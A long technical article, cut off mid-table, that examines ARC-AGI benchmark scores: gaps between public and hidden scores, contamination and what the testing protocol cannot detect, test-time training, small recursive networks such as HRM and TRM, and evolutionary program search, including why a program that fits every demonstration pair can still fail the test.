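Chance is unlikely to explain icecuber's 22-point drop, which is about five times the standard error for sets of this size. Contaminated training data can't explain it either, because the program searches with hand-written operations and isn't a language model. The remaining explanations are that the public tasks were easier and that the chosen operations happened to suit them. If the public tasks were much easier, Greenblatt's score should have dropped too. Chance may have kept it from dropping, because a score of 43% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

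The foundation now allows for known differences in difficulty between task sets when deciding whether to accept an outside system's score. On ARC-AGI-1, it expects a higher score on the public tasks and accepts a difference of up to 10 points. Greenblatt's system would meet that standard, but icecuber would not. On ARC-AGI-2, whose task sets are matched in difficulty, the foundation accepts a difference of up to 3 points.

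Three points is a small difference for sets of 120 tasks. If each task were drawn independently from the same pool, a system that could solve half of the pool would show a larger difference more often than not, even without overfitting. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this noise, but a system that narrowly fails the check may have failed by chance.

The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time, and a smaller gap can be a bad sign. Suppose a model scores 60% on public tasks and 50% on semi-private ones, and a year later its successor scores 75% and 74%. If the first gap existed because the model had seen the public tasks, the successor may have seen both sets. But the gap could also have narrowed because the successor improved most on harder tasks, and it has to shrink anyway as both scores approach 100%.

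On ARC-AGI-3, the tolerance is 15 points. The foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3*, from April 2026, describes the public games as "materially easier" than the hidden ones, but in its current testing policy the foundation describes the public games as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private games.

The few published pairs of scores mostly support the earlier description. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra at 2.3% and 0.8%. But three of the 25 public games had appeared in a preview before the launch, and they can contribute up to 12 points to the public score, so prior exposure to them could account for the whole difference.

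Which description is right matters because, if the semi-private games are easier, leaking them would raise the higher of the two scores and widen the gap, so anyone watching for a narrowing gap would miss the leak.

### What the protocol can't detect

ARC Prize has to trust providers to honor their zero-data-retention agreements because it can't inspect their servers. In its policy, it acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time," which is why it calls the set semi-private. It also can't see what a model does behind the provider's service. It gives models no tools on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that they could be using their own.

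According to a Stanford page on *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation publishes results for individual games only for the public set, and just a single total for each hidden set. Independent researchers therefore can't check whether a model does suspiciously well on a few hidden games.

Even without a leak, a model may recognize the kind of test it is taking. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt gave the grids as integers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is correct in ARC's color code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't suggest that hidden tasks had leaked, because the code is public. It also complicates the comparison with people. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, neither the human players nor the models are told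 that they are taking an ARC test, but a model might work it out anyway.

Developers know the format too, and may prepare a model for it without seeing any hidden tasks. In the list Zeng and colleagues compiled in September 2026, no model whose training data ended before ARC-AGI-3 launched scored above 7.8% on the semi-private games. The two models with later cutoffs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.2% and 62.7% in the standard harness.

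The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on puzzles of this type. It notes that on a private collection of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 did about as well as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, so its gains there seem narrower. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, and later models tend to be better at most things, so the scores alone can't show whether it trained on such puzzles. The testing protocol can't show this either, because it controls access to the tasks, not what companies train on.

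### Three hard cases

The simplest of these is a model trained on the public training tasks, which is what those tasks are for in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Both separations hold as long as the model is scored on hidden tasks. Between-task separation fails if the model is scored on public tasks that were in its training data, which can easily happen by accident. ARC Prize warned in 2024 that many language models had been trained on data from the code-sharing site GitHub that included solutions to the public evaluation tasks.

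ARC-AGI-3 has no training set, and the foundation doesn't count scores on the public games. To show how little those scores can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on all 25 games by replaying human moves. The agent software that Zeng and colleagues built is a less clear-cut example. With Claude Fable 5, it scored 99.2% on the public games by writing and testing programs that describe each game as it played. The model's training data ended before the launch, so it could have seen at most the preview games. But the researchers could study all 25 games while they developed the software. They had little choice but to use the public games, because ARC Prize doesn't release the hidden ones for general academic use. Between-task separation therefore held for the model, except possibly on the preview games, but not for the software's developers.

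The second case is a person who has solved 400 public tasks, the number in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. This person hasn't seen any hidden task, so both separations hold again. But at 30 seconds per task, they have had more than three hours of practice and have probably learned what sorts of rules the designers like. Chollet's formula would therefore rate them below a beginner with the same score. If they wrote a solver, they could also put what they had learned into its code.

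ARC Prize tries to keep such practice out of its human baselines. In the ARC-AGI-3 preview, it counted only a player's first run on each game, and for the official baseline it tested people under supervision. Those participants still tried about nine games per session, so although each game was new to them, they knew the format fairly well by the ninth.

The hardest case is a private task that shares its rule with a public one. Suppose a hidden task has 5 by 5 grids, and the solver must fill each with its only non-background color. Between-task separation holds because nobody outside the foundation has seen the task, but that doesn't guarantee that its rule is new. A solver that has stored the rule from the public 2 by 2 puzzle only has to recognize it.

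The foundation describes the tasks in the first two versions as "reasonably unique." For ARC-AGI-3, the designers used a more precise test. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

This test can count two games as distinct even when their solutions are mostly the same. If two games have 400-line solutions that share 300 lines, a program that solves both needs those 300 lines plus 100 for each game, or 500 in total. That is only 37.5% shorter than the 800 lines of two separate solutions, so the games pass as distinct, although anyone who has solved one already has three-quarters of the solution to the other.

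If the separate solutions are as short as possible, the test catches almost no pairs. The joint program can't be shorter than the longer of the two solutions, because it also has to solve the game that solution was written for. It can therefore reach the 50% mark only if both solutions are the same length and a single program of that length solves both games. Designers' solutions are probably longer than necessary, so the test may catch a few more pairs. Unless a hidden game is a near-duplicate, its novelty depends on the designers' judgment.

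## Training a model on the examples inside a test task

If a hidden task has a new rule, a model can infer it only from the demonstration pairs. A language model usually does this by reading the pairs in its prompt, with its weights fixed. Test-time training updates the weights on those pairs before the model answers.

A neural network can easily overfit when it trains on only three pairs. The usual remedy is to turn the pairs into many practice tasks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of how much this could help on ARC-AGI-1.

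### From three pairs to hundreds of practice tasks

Their method goes through these steps for each test task:

1. Hold out one demonstration pair. The model gets the other pairs as examples and has to produce the output of the held-out pair. Each pair takes a turn.
2. Make variants of each practice task by rotating, reflecting or recoloring all its grids in the same way, and by changing the order of the examples.
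3. Train on the practice tasks. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only an adapter, a small set of extra weights for this one task.
4. Have the adapted model solve the real task in several orientations.
5. Undo the rotation or reflection in each answer.
6. Take a vote. The three most common grids from each orientation go into a final round, and the two most common grids there become the two attempts.

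The next task starts from the original model with a new adapter.

A task with three demonstration pairs yields three practice tasks, each made by holding out a different pair. The two remaining pairs can go in either order, which makes six. A grid has eight orientations (four rotations, each with or without a mirror flip), which brings the total to 48, and ten recolorings of each would bring it to 480. Akyürek and colleagues also shifted and enlarged grids, and capped the total at 250 per task to save time. Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 tasks on one A100 graphics processor, or roughly seven minutes per task.

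All these practice tasks come from the same three pairs, so they contain no new evidence about the rule. In the 2 by 2 puzzle, holding out pair 1 shows that a rule based only on the bottom-left cell is wrong, because that rule fits pairs 2 and 3 but not pair 1. But the mistaken rule of using the color in the left column fits all three pairs, so no holdout can rule it out.

Rotation doesn't rule it out either. A quarter turn clockwise moves the colored cells to the top row in all three pairs, so a model could still get every practice task right by checking which side the examples have their color on. That rule is more complicated than using whichever color isn't the background, which works in every orientation. Rotation can therefore push a network toward the simpler rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it.

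### Results with language models

To find out which steps mattered, the researchers used the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which they had already trained on synthetic puzzles. They tested it on 80 public evaluation tasks, 20 at each of four difficulty levels.

| Version | Tasks solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No extra training signal from the examples' own outputs | 26 |
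| One adapter shared by all the tasks | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, without other pairs as examples | 18 |
| No rotation, reflection or other changes to the grids | 13 |

(The paper prints the 5, 26 and 29 as percentages, but the losses it gives for the other versions make sense only if these are numbers of tasks.)

The variants made the biggest difference. The shared adapter probably did worse because all ARC tasks look alike, so what the model learned from one could interfere with another.

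Test-time training raised the score of a larger, eight-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full set of 400 public evaluation tasks. The same procedure reached 53.0% with another team's model. Combined with that team's program-writing system, it reached about 62%, slightly above the human average of 60.2% that the paper cites.

The combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. That drop is larger than the 10 points ARC Prize now accepts on ARC-AGI-1. The researchers suggest that the semi-private tasks were less like the training data. They also acknowledge that they tuned settings such as the learning rate on the 80 public tasks, and that Llama's original training data may have included public tasks. The semi-private score is therefore a better measure of how well the system solves new tasks.

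The method also helps with problems that, unlike ARC grids, can't be rotated. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks, test-time training with ten examples per task raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on the task of evaluating logical expressions.

Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training for the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions. The ARChitects won in 2024, and the 2025 winner, NVARC, built on their system and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. NVARC scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 at about 20 cents per task. The ARChitects came second in 2025 with 16.53%, using a new model that repeatedly refines its own answer. MindsAI came third with 12.64% by combining test-time training with voting over altered versions of each task. The scoring tasks were private, so these results are better evidence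 than public scores that the method can handle unfamiliar rules.

### CompressARC: a new network for every puzzle

Those systems started with pretrained models. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a program that instead creates a new network for each puzzle, with 76,000 randomly initialized weights, and trains it on that puzzle alone. Training takes 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes.

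A network with so little data needs some reason to prefer the intended rule to all the others that fit. CompressARC uses the principle of minimum description length, which favors the shortest complete description of the data. The network turns an array of random numbers into a full set of grids for the puzzle, and training minimizes this quantity:

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids)

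The first term is the number of bits needed to store the information in the array. The network learns to draw its array from the distribution N(μ, Σ). The further this distribution is from N(0, I), which is pure noise and needs no bits, the more bits it needs. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the network's mistakes in the known grids, which are the demonstration pairs and the test input. The test output adds nothing to L because it is unknown, so the network can fill that grid in any way.

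In the 2 by 2 puzzle, a network could store the three demonstration outputs cell by cell, which takes 12 entries. It could store less by keeping each pair's color once and spreading it over the output grid. A network that treats the test pair the same way will fill the missing grid with 8s, although no term in L rewards this.

Liao and Gu followed this process in a harder puzzle, where the solver has to color boxes by position, with red for up, blue for down, green for right and yellow for left. After 50 training steps, the network had copied the lines between the boxes into its answer. After 200 steps it was drawing large patches of color that stopped at the lines, and by 350 it had matched colors to directions. They found that the trained network had stored the positions of the lines and a table linking colors to directions, so in this case, at least, it had extracted the rule from the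 puzzle.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. A standard image-processing network trained only on the same demonstration pairs solved 0.75%, so access to the pairs helps very little without a good way of learning from them.

Much of CompressARC's advantage comes from its design. Liao and Gu built the network to treat all colors and orientations alike, and gave it operations suited to grids, such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They also used the public training puzzles to improve the design, though they never trained the network on them. In terms of Chollet's formula, CompressARC has substantial priors but very little experience.

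### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Another group of small networks trains on many tasks at once. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that it scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with 27 million parameters, no pretraining and "only about 1000 training examples." OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger model, had scored 34.5%.

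HRM has two connected modules, a slow one meant for planning and a fast one meant for details. An outer loop feeds the result back into the model for up to 16 rounds of refinement, and training adjusts the weights after every round.

HRM receives only one input grid and a puzzle ID, a code that identifies the task and how its grids have been rotated or recolored. A language model, by contrast, receives the demonstration pairs along with the test input. During training, HRM learns to associate each ID with a transformation, which it then applies to the test input when given the same ID.

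A model that learns a representation of each puzzle ID needs the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks in its training data. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), which evaluates such models, calls this protocol "transductive," meaning that the model can adapt to the particular test tasks during training. Each demonstration pair becomes a separate training example, and the test input is left out of training. Only the learned representation of the puzzle ID links the pairs to the test input.

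### What ARC Prize found when it took HRM apart

HRM attracted enough attention that ARC Prize tested it on hidden tasks and then changed its parts one at a time. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that the model did well for its size. It scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize gives its score on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks as 41%, so the drop was on the high side of normal. ARC Prize had expected that a model overfitted to the public tasks might fall to 10% or less.

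The "1000 training examples" turned out to be 960 whole tasks, with up to 1,000 altered versions of each. They came from three collections:

| Source of demonstration pairs | Tasks | Kept in the experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 public training set | 400 | No |
| ConceptARC | 160 | No |
| ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set | 400 | Yes |

ARC Prize removed the first two collections, which held more than half of the training tasks, and trained HRM only on the demonstration pairs of the 400 tasks it would be scored on. Its score fell from 41% to 31%, which is about three-quarters of the original score.

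ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance came from training on the evaluation tasks, and that HRM was essentially doing test-time training without pretraining, much like CompressARC. Training encodes a small program for each task in the network's weights, and the puzzle ID selects which program to run. ARC Prize didn't consider this a data leak because the model never trained on the hidden outputs.

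Other changes undercut the claim that the hierarchical design was responsible for HRM's score. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM. The outer loop mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from refining during training. The altered versions of each task also helped, but 300 per task worked nearly as well as 1,000.

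The experiment didn't isolate what HRM learns from a single task, because it still trained one network on all 400 evaluation tasks together. HRM could have learned some of the same things from those 400 tasks as from the 560 other tasks, such as how shapes move or repeat. ARC Prize guessed that HRM would score about the same as CompressARC if it were trained on each task separately.

### Training on one task at a time

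*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor to HRM that has a single two-layer network. TRM stores a current answer and working notes as numbers, and alternates between updating the notes and improving the answer. Like HRM, it trains on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs and learns a separate representation for every version of every puzzle. It answers 1,000 versions of each test input and takes a vote. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

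*Less is More* gives TRM's size as 7 million parameters, not counting the puzzle representations. These would add nearly 500 million parameters, because there are 960 tasks with 1,000 versions each, and each version has its own representation of 512 numbers.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an even cheaper model from 2026, a small transformer that trains on public training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test outputs hidden. Training and answering took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% without a refinement loop, which suggests that the loop isn't necessary for this level of performance.

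Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, retrained TRM under a stricter protocol, in which the model adapts to one evaluation task, answers it, and resets before the next. They did the same with VARC, a network that treats the grids as images. These are the best scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks under each arrangement:

| Model | From scratch, one task at a time | Pretrained on public training tasks, then one task at a time | All tasks together |
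|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | | |
| HRM | | | 40.3% |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| Vakde's transformer | 20% | | 44% |
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% | |

ARC Prize's guess was about right for models like TRM, and Vakde's transformer also lost more than half its score when it was trained on each task alone. But the approach can score above 20%, since VARC reached 35.5% without pretraining.

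The table also shows that pretraining on other tasks nearly doubled TRM's score, which qualifies ARC Prize's finding that learning from other tasks has limited benefits. HRM probably lost only 10 points in the removal experiment because the 400 remaining tasks could teach it many of the same things. Each task's own demonstration pairs were essential, but they don't account for three-quarters of HRM's score by themselves.

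These scores also depend on the amount of training. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck compared two amounts, which for a task with three demonstration pairs come to about 15,300 and 300,300 presentations of a training example. The longer training raised the score in every comparison, by a median of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. It also increased the time per task from a few minutes at most to 22–30 minutes. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between settings may be noise.

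### Is this training on the test set?

After ARC Prize published its analysis, Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, summed up the finding about HRM as "it mostly just memorized answers." Vakde's model drew a similar complaint, that it was "training on test." The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The evaluation tasks are the test set.
2. The developers trained the model on examples from those tasks.
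3. A model that has trained on its test set can get a high score by memorizing it.
4. The score is therefore no evidence that the model can generalize.

The second premise is true, but "test set" means something different in the first premise than in the third. In the cat-and-dog example, a model trained on the test photographs can recall their labels. In an ARC task, the demonstration pairs are part of the question, and only the test output is the answer.

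Memorizing a test task's demonstration pairs earns no credit. A program that has stored the three pairs of the 2 by 2 puzzle contains outputs of all 1s, all 4s and all 6s, but the correct test output is all 8s. The standard network that scored 0.75% had also trained on the demonstration pairs.

The reply depends on the test outputs being hidden. On public tasks, the developer is responsible for hiding them, and a mistake in the code could let the answers into the training data. For HRM's semi-private result, ARC Prize ran the training itself on tasks whose outputs the developers didn't have, and the model still scored 32%.

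A separate objection concerns training on test inputs, as CompressARC does. Vakde's earlier model, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, learned to predict input grids as well as outputs, and critics said that this leaked information. Vakde answered that every solver receives the test input and may learn from it, which is correct under ARC's rules. Vakde has since stopped training on inputs and found that the two approaches score about the same.

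Vakde accepts one criticism, that training a model on all the test tasks at once is unrealistic because a person usually meets new problems one at a time. The drop from 44% to 20% shows how much this matters for Vakde's model.

### Which claims survive

These systems can learn a rule from a few examples, as claimed. CompressARC is the clearest case because it trains on one puzzle and no other data. The systems that train on many tasks together must also infer each rule from a few pairs, but they can use what they learn from hundreds of other tasks. "About 1000 training examples" is therefore a fair description of how many tasks HRM has to train on, which is still very little data compared with what a language model gets. It would be misleading as a description of how much training HRM does.

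A score obtained this way is much weaker evidence that a fixed model can generalize to new tasks. HRM can't attempt a task whose puzzle ID wasn't in its training data. TRM also depends on these IDs. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a trained TRM the usual test inputs but replaced the puzzle IDs with a blank or random one. Its score fell from 40% to zero. With the correct IDs but no voting, it still scored 29.25%.

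This also affects the comparison with o3-mini-high, which received the demonstration pairs in its prompt and answered with fixed weights. HRM had trained on those pairs in many altered versions. The comparison fairly measures which complete procedure solves more tasks, but it doesn't show that a trained HRM is better than o3-mini at a task it wasn't trained on. The Llama model with eight billion parameters was tested both ways, and scored 18.3% with fixed weights and 47.1% with test-time training.

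The small networks do learn some things that carry over to new tasks. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) pretrained a version of TRM on 1,280 public tasks for more than 700,000 steps, then adapted it to the hidden competition tasks in 12,500 steps. It scored 6.67% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, close to the original TRM's 7.8% on the public ones, with far less training during the test. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026), Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck freeze the network in a version of VARC and train only the numbers that represent the new task. They report that this alone solves a significant fraction of tasks, and that training the rest of the network as well adds a moderate improvement. On the tasks solved with the network frozen, it could already carry out the transformation, and training on the demonstration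 pairs only had to select it.

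## Evolutionary search for the rule of a single task

Test-time training stores what a model learns from the demonstration pairs in its weights, where it is hard to inspect. An evolutionary search instead looks for an explicit rule, written as a short program or a paragraph of English. It generates candidate rules, scores them, keeps the best and makes variants of those, repeating until one fits or the budget runs out. Chollet and colleagues call this kind of cycle a refinement loop and describe its emergence as the defining theme of 2025.

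Evolutionary search uses a score called fitness to decide which candidates survive. In some uses, such as Google DeepMind's algorithm-finding system AlphaEvolve, fitness can be the quantity people want to improve. On a grid task, fitness is calculated from the demonstration pairs, so it is only a proxy for success on the hidden output.

### One search, step by step

In the 2 by 2 puzzle, each demonstration input has a single colored cell, at the top left in pair 1 and at the bottom left in pairs 2 and 3, and that color fills the output. In the test input, the colored cell is at the bottom right. Suppose a language model starts with three guesses at the rule, and the search counts how many of the 12 demonstration output cells each guess gets right.

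| Candidate rule | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Fitness | Answer to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 0 / 0 8 |
| Fill with the top-left color | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 33% | 0 0 / 0 0 |
| Fill with the bottom-left color | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 67% | 0 0 / 0 0 |

The search drops the first guess and combines the other two into a new rule, which uses the top-left color if there is one and the bottom-left color otherwise. The new rule gets all 12 cells right. It is the left-column rule again, and it turns the test input into a blank grid.

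If the search stops there, it fails the task even though its rule has perfect fitness. If it continues, the model may also propose filling the grid with the one color that isn't background. That rule also gets all 12 cells right, and it turns every cell of the test input into an 8. The two rules have the same fitness but give different answers on the test input. The solver has two attempts, so it can submit both answers and solve the task.

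### The settings of a real search

Dyachenko (2026), in *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2*, gives the full settings of a search that works like this on a larger scale:

1. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, describes the rule in words, picks from a list of 41 operations, sets their parameters and writes programs of up to 20 instructions.
2. The search fills two separate populations of 4,000 programs each. The model's programs supply 40% of each population, and random programs built from permitted operations supply the rest.
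3. Every program runs on all the demonstration inputs.
4. The search repeatedly draws two programs and makes the fitter one a parent. A child takes each of its 20 instructions from one of two parents at random, with a small chance of a random change. The best 2% of programs survive unaltered.
5. The loop ends when a program reproduces every demonstration output, or after 200 generations or ten minutes.
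6. The first program that fits produces the answer.

The search uses the language model only in the first step. A full run scores about 1.6 million programs. With the printed mutation settings, only about four of the 8,000 programs in a generation would change at random, so nearly all new programs would come from recombining old ones.

The model's own programs solved 2 of 60 public tasks, and the search solved 4 more. Dyachenko describes these as ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, but the task codes in the paper appear to belong to the older and mostly easier ARC-AGI-1.

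Fitness in this system is the share of correct cells:

fitness = correct output cells in all demonstration pairs / all output cells in those pairs

Partial credit lets the search rank imperfect programs, but it is a poor guide to how close a program is to the rule. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) found in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that about 70% of pairs in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks keep the size of the input, and that the rule changes only 12% of the cells in the median pair of that kind. A program that only copies the input therefore gets about 88% of the cells right in such a pair. When Dyachenko started the search from random programs on three tasks that the full system had solved, the best programs got 80%, 94% and 83% of the cells right after 200 generations, but none got every cell right.

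Other systems count whole grids, so a program that gets two of three outputs exactly right scores 67%. That avoids rewarding copies, but a program based on the right idea that gets one cell wrong in every grid scores zero.

### From evolved Python to evolved English

Jeremy Berman built two of the best-known searches, in which a language model revises the candidates in every generation. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) summarizes both. In the 2024 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python functions, the search scored them on the demonstration pairs, and the model revised the top performers. This version reached 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $29 per task. In the 2025 version, Grok-4 wrote and revised instructions in English, and the result rose to 79.6% at $8.42 per task.

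Some ideas, such as "the shape that looks broken," are easier to express in English than in code. But a computer can't execute English, so a language model has to follow the instructions on every demonstration input before the search can score them. This requires model calls, and the model may make a mistake even when the rule is correct. A Python program runs exactly as written and uses almost no compute. Berman changed both the model and the language between the two versions, so the higher score may be due more to Grok-4 than to English.

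The startup Poetiq built a loop that resembles debugging more than evolutionary search. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), a language model writes code for the task, the system runs and checks the code and fixes errors, and several independent runs contribute to the final answer. ARC Prize verified this harness with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Chollet and colleagues report that the model alone scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task, and that the harness raised the score to 54% at $31 per task, about 38 times the cost.

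Poetiq later reported 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, but this was on the public tasks, which may have been in the model's training data. One observer objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI. Poetiq replied that its ARC solver is specialized but that the larger system behind it is meant for general use, a claim the ARC scores can't support.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a 2026 program that searches without a neural network. Its proposals come from hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge, and an evolutionary search then looks for the programs that best compress the task. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Each task took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035.

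Two other searches also used no language model. Dyachenko's randomly started runs never fit a task. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs on all 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, none of which found a program that fit any task's demonstrations. AlexNot's score suggests that these searches lacked knowledge of which rules are plausible, which either a language model or a programmer can supply.

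Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, and scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh scored between 28.5% and 29.9% in four runs of a released NVARC model without AlexNot, so AlexNot's symbolic search probably added only two or three points.

| System | What proposes the rules | Form of a rule | Tasks | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
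| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Python | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | about $29 |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok-4 | English | ARC-AGI-1 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Poetiq, verified | Gemini 3 Pro | Code | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| Poetiq, later version | GPT-5.2 | Code | ARC-AGI-2, public | 75% | under $8 |
| AlexNot, 2026 | Hand-written pattern-matchers | Symbolic program | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |

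All of these systems start from scratch on each task. Some others, such as the one Eric Pang built in 2025, carry code over from one task to the next.

### Agents that write and test programs

In Berman's searches, a fixed procedure determines which candidates to keep and when to request revisions. In the coding agents from the 2026 competition, the language model makes more of those choices. It can write a program, run it, and use the errors to choose what to try next.

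In Frieder's system, several agents work independently on each ARC-AGI-2 task, writing and testing programs in separate workspaces. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids. Dyachenko's two populations similarly never exchange programs, so that a bad idea that takes over one doesn't spread to the other. Frieder attributes the system's 87.22% score to many complementary choices in design, inference and training, so the score can't be credited to the search alone.

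Moghe and Chin tested how much an agent gains from being able to start over. They ran DeepSeek V3.2 on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The model solved 15.5% when asked for the output grid directly. In their first system, five explorer agents described patterns in the demonstrations, and five more agents turned the descriptions into Python. That system solved 57.5% at $0.25 per task. Letting the agents repair programs that failed some of the demonstrations accounted for less than one percentage point of that score.

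In the second system, an agent whose program keeps failing can also send out new explorers, with a note listing the ideas it has ruled out. This gives the agent a way to drop a wrong idea. Moghe and Chin had noticed that agents often diagnosed a failure correctly but kept editing a program built on the wrong idea. The change raised the score to 67.25%, at $0.62 per task.

Competition entrants have to do all this within Kaggle's twelve-hour limit, an average of three minutes for each of the 240 hidden tasks. Nguyen and Trinh calculated that the 27-billion-parameter model they used could generate about 62,000 tokens per test input in that time, enough for one long attempt but not two.

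They asked the model to follow each answer with a Python program, which their system could check against the demonstrations. When they asked for the program in a separate request, the semi-private score fell from 26.81% to 21.39%, because rereading the earlier reasoning used up almost two of the twelve hours and many tasks got no answer. When the model wrote the program in the same request as the answer, the score rose from 33.61% to 37.22%. Their best result, 56.67%, came from a larger model with a tool for checking programs.

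The target for the 2026 contest was 85% on the private tasks within Kaggle's limits. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the top score would win the grand prize even if it missed the target, because this was the benchmark's last year as an official Kaggle competition. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation," but that description is too general to make Chen's result evidence for evolutionary search. The result does show that a system without internet access can solve about nine in ten hidden tasks at an average of three minutes each.

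### Why a perfect fit is weak evidence

Most of these systems treat a program as promising once it reproduces every demonstration output. This is weaker evidence that the program is correct when many wrong programs also reproduce those outputs.

Suppose a search produces 500 candidates for a task, of which 5 are correct and so pass every demonstration pair. Suppose also that each of the 495 wrong candidates has a 20% chance of passing any one pair, independently of the other pairs. With three pairs, 495 × 0.2³ ≈ 4 wrong candidates pass them all.

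| Demonstration pairs | Correct programs left | Wrong programs left | Chance that a survivor is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 86% |

With the usual three pairs, a survivor picked at random is correct only slightly more than half the time. On a harder task, where only 0.1% of the candidates are correct, the search would keep an average of 0.5 correct programs and still about 4 wrong ones, so a survivor would have an 11% chance of being correct.

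Even these figures are optimistic, because a rule that passes one pair is more likely to pass the others. The pairs of a task can share accidental features, and a rule that relies on such a feature passes all of them. The left-column rule would pass any additional pair with its color on the left.

Suppose that 50 of the 495 wrong candidates rely on an accident of this kind and pass every pair, while the other 445 pass each pair 11% of the time. The average wrong candidate still passes a given pair 20% of the time. But after three pairs, about 51 wrong programs remain instead of 4, and only 9% of the remaining programs are correct. More pairs with the same accident would eliminate hardly any of the wrong programs, whereas a single pair without it would eliminate all 50 that rely on it.

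Selection makes the problem worse. The calculation assumes that the candidates were written before any were checked, but an evolutionary search rewrites candidates because they failed a pair. The combined rule in the 2 by 2 example passes pair 1 only because the search added the top-left case to make it pass. At the extreme, a program that only stored the demonstration outputs would have perfect fitness. Moghe and Chin found milder versions of this in their agents' records, where a model that kept using a wrong idea added arithmetic that fit the demonstrations but not the test.

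The surviving programs also produce the next generation. If a wrong program does well early, the population fills with its descendants. These are likely to share its mistake, so a thousand of them may provide little more evidence about the task's rule than one.

Dyachenko's results hint weakly at this effect. The search found fitting programs for six tasks that the model hadn't already fit. The four that appeared by generation 80 were right on the test, and the two that took 102 and 162 generations were wrong. Longer selection may have produced worse rules, or harder tasks may take longer and fail more often. The pattern could also be luck, since the two failures would come last by chance one time in 15.

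### How often fitting programs fail

Three studies report how many programs or tasks passed every demonstration and then failed the test.

| Study | What it counts | Fit every demonstration | Failed the test |
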